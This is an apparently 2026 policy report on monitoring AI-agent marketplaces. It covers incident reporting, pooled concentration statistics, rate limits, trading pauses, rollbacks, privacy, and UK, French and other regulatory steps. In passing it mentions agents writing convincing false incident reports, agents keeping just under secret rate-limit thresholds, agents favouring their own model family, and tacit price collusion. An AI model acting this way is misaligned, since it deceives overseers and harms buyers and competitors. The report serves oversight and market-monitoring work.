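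Companies could also share incident reports. Chan and colleagues want agents to be able to file them too, because an agent may be the only witness to another agent's misbehaviour. The system would have to filter out false reports, which agents can easily write and make convincing. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, might encourage companies to admit failures, and Reid and colleagues note that existing public databases mostly record harm that has already become public. But incident reports suit sudden failures, not gradual changes such as a seller gaining a tenth of a percentage point of market share a day, because no single event would prompt a report.

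Pooled statistics would be more useful for detecting slow changes. Marketplaces would have to send each coded owner's total sales to a neutral body, which would add up each owner's sales across marketplaces and publish the combined HHI. The marketplaces' separate HHIs wouldn't be enough, because the combined figure depends on whether the same companies sell on more than one marketplace.

Even totals can reveal confidential information. If only two agents sell a certain type of translation, each can subtract its own sales from the published total to find the other's. Statistical offices usually withhold such totals.

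Publishing detailed prices can also help sellers collude. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete to strengthen competition, but prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. Any public price series for agents should therefore be delayed and averaged.

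Researchers need more detail than the public does. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms, but only from those with at least 45 million users in the EU. A marketplace for agents could offer similar access voluntarily. Researchers could send the operator calculations to run and receive only the results, so individual records would never leave the company.

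### Responding to a warning

Most warnings will probably be false. Suppose a market has real trouble on 5 days out of 1,000, and an alarm goes off on 4 of them. If it also goes off on 2 percent of the other 995 days, that adds about 20 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is real. The first response should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse.

| Response | Suitable warning | Who could do it | Main risk |
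|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Almost any first alarm | Marketplace operator or authority | Harm continues in the meantime |
| Limit rates | A sudden surge in orders or payments | Marketplace operator, payment company or model provider | Busy, honest sellers lose trade |
| Pause trading | Prices or orders spiralling within minutes | Marketplace operator | Panic and unfinished jobs |
| Require alternative suppliers | Dependence on one model or data source | Large buyers, marketplace operator or authority | Higher costs |
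| Open a competition inquiry | Lasting dominance or suspected collusion | Competition authority | Slow, and may discourage price cuts |
| Change market rules | A pattern caused by the market's design | Marketplace operator or authority | Unexpected side effects |

An investigation can start with the innocent explanations. If ten sellers raise their prices together, an operator can check within hours whether inference became more expensive or a provider updated its model.

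Rate limits give investigators more time. Reid and colleagues suggest short compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction, and limits that tighten in stages. They want operators to keep the exact thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them, but honest sellers can't plan around a limit they don't know. Delays must also suit the type of transaction. British payment firms may hold a suspected fraudulent payment for up to 72 hours, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026), but a delay that long would be impractical for a research agent that sells answers in seconds for one cent each.

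Stock exchanges have long used automatic pauses. American exchanges generally stop share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with a first limit of 5 percent. The rule closed the market early on two days, and China abandoned it within a week of introducing it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the limit stopped them. AI agents that know a limit could do the same much faster.

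A pause on one marketplace might also push trade onto another or leave jobs half finished. If M stopped payments for an hour, research agents might not be able to pay for data they had already ordered on N. In an open environment, nobody can pause everything. Reid and colleagues note that it's unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

Undoing transactions is harder still. Chan and colleagues discuss *rollbacks*, which reverse an agent's actions, but warn that principals may supervise their agents less carefully if someone else will fix the agents' mistakes. A blockchain payment can't normally be reversed without the recipient's cooperation. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze a wallet's holdings. Since nearly all x402 payments use USDC, this gives Circle considerable power over the market.

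Measures against dominance can punish a seller for being efficient. Suppose a leader charges 1.25 cents per job and does 80 percent of a million jobs, while its rivals charge 1.40 cents. If a rule capped its share at 50 percent and prices stayed the same, 300,000 jobs would go to more expensive sellers, and buyers would pay $450 more, an increase of about 3.5 percent. Requiring large buyers to keep a tested backup supplier would usually cost less and still protect them if the leader failed.

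A competition inquiry suits cases where the market leader has high margins, new sellers keep failing and customers stay after a price rise. Inquiries often take years, and agent markets could change completely in that time. They also can't do much about tacit collusion, which is generally legal.

Changing the market's rules may then work better than an inquiry. If buyers always take the first offer, the operator could show all the offers together. But rules can have side effects, as when Diagon's agents began to favour their own model family after learning which models their partners used. An operator should first test a new rule in a simulation or on part of the market.

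### Privacy, power and the case for starting early

Purchases can reveal a company's plans. If the furniture maker buys ten reports on oak prices in a week, it may be preparing a large order, and a timber supplier who found out could raise its prices. An organisation that collected purchase records from every market would know a great deal about many companies and people. The danger is greater if the monitor also competes in the market, because a model provider that sells its own agents could learn which rivals are growing and who their customers are.

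Reporting can also cost more than a small seller earns. The typical x402 seller makes too little to justify even one hour of paperwork a month. It would be better to put the duty to report on marketplaces and payment companies. On x402, that would mean a few dozen facilitators instead of every seller. But facilitators don't know about losing bids or the models behind each sale, so their reports would support only the simpler measures.

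Reid and colleagues argue that monitoring is cheaper to build while markets are forming and may be impossible to add later. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that agents have a reason to use a separate channel while they struggle with websites designed for people, but that this reason will disappear as they improve. An observer who starts collecting data after a seller has become dominant also has no baseline for comparison, and can't recover earlier bids if the marketplace didn't store them.

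The argument against is that the market is tiny and its technology may not last. A detailed reporting standard designed around x402 in 2026 could be useless within two years, and heavy rules could favour the large companies that can afford to comply.

These arguments support collecting a little data early. Marketplaces could store quotes, bids and sales in a common format, using codes for owners and leaving out personal names, and contribute weekly totals to a shared pool. This would cost them little and preserve a baseline for later comparison. A central database of every agent's transactions would be much harder to justify before there is evidence of a sizeable market or of harm.

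### What authorities had done by late 2026

British regulators have been particularly active, but mainly to protect consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) is a joint statement from the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed it with a statement on the launch of Meta's personal agent Muse in November. CMA (2026) confirms that companies offering such agents must treat customers fairly and give them clear information.

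Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes another report by the same group of regulators, on consumers and AI. That report found that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved, and some respondents asked for traceable logs of agents' actions. Such logs could help reconstruct individual purchases, but measuring a market would still require someone to combine them.

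The Financial Conduct Authority's plans are closer to what monitoring needs. The authority intends to develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). If the framework requires firms to link agents to their principals, it could make concentration by owner easier to measure in finance. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the authority is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or invest at speed and scale, and that some of these products may need its authorisation.

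The British Treasury held a consultation from 14 July to 6 October that asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change when agents make payments, according to Mondaq's *HM Treasury Proposes Major Overhaul Of UK Payments Regulation*. The Straits Times' *Australia vows to manage AI agent shoppers, surveillance pricing* reports that Australia is still reviewing whether its competition laws need updating for agents that shop. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity.

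France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has gone further in measuring a market. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84 percent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Even if the three had equal shares of 28 percent, they would contribute 3 × 28² = 2,352 to the HHI, above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The authority also ran an experiment with two agents to see how they recommended products and cited sources, a method that doesn't depend on companies' records. But the 84 percent figure measures the market for supplying agents to users, not what those agents buy from one another.
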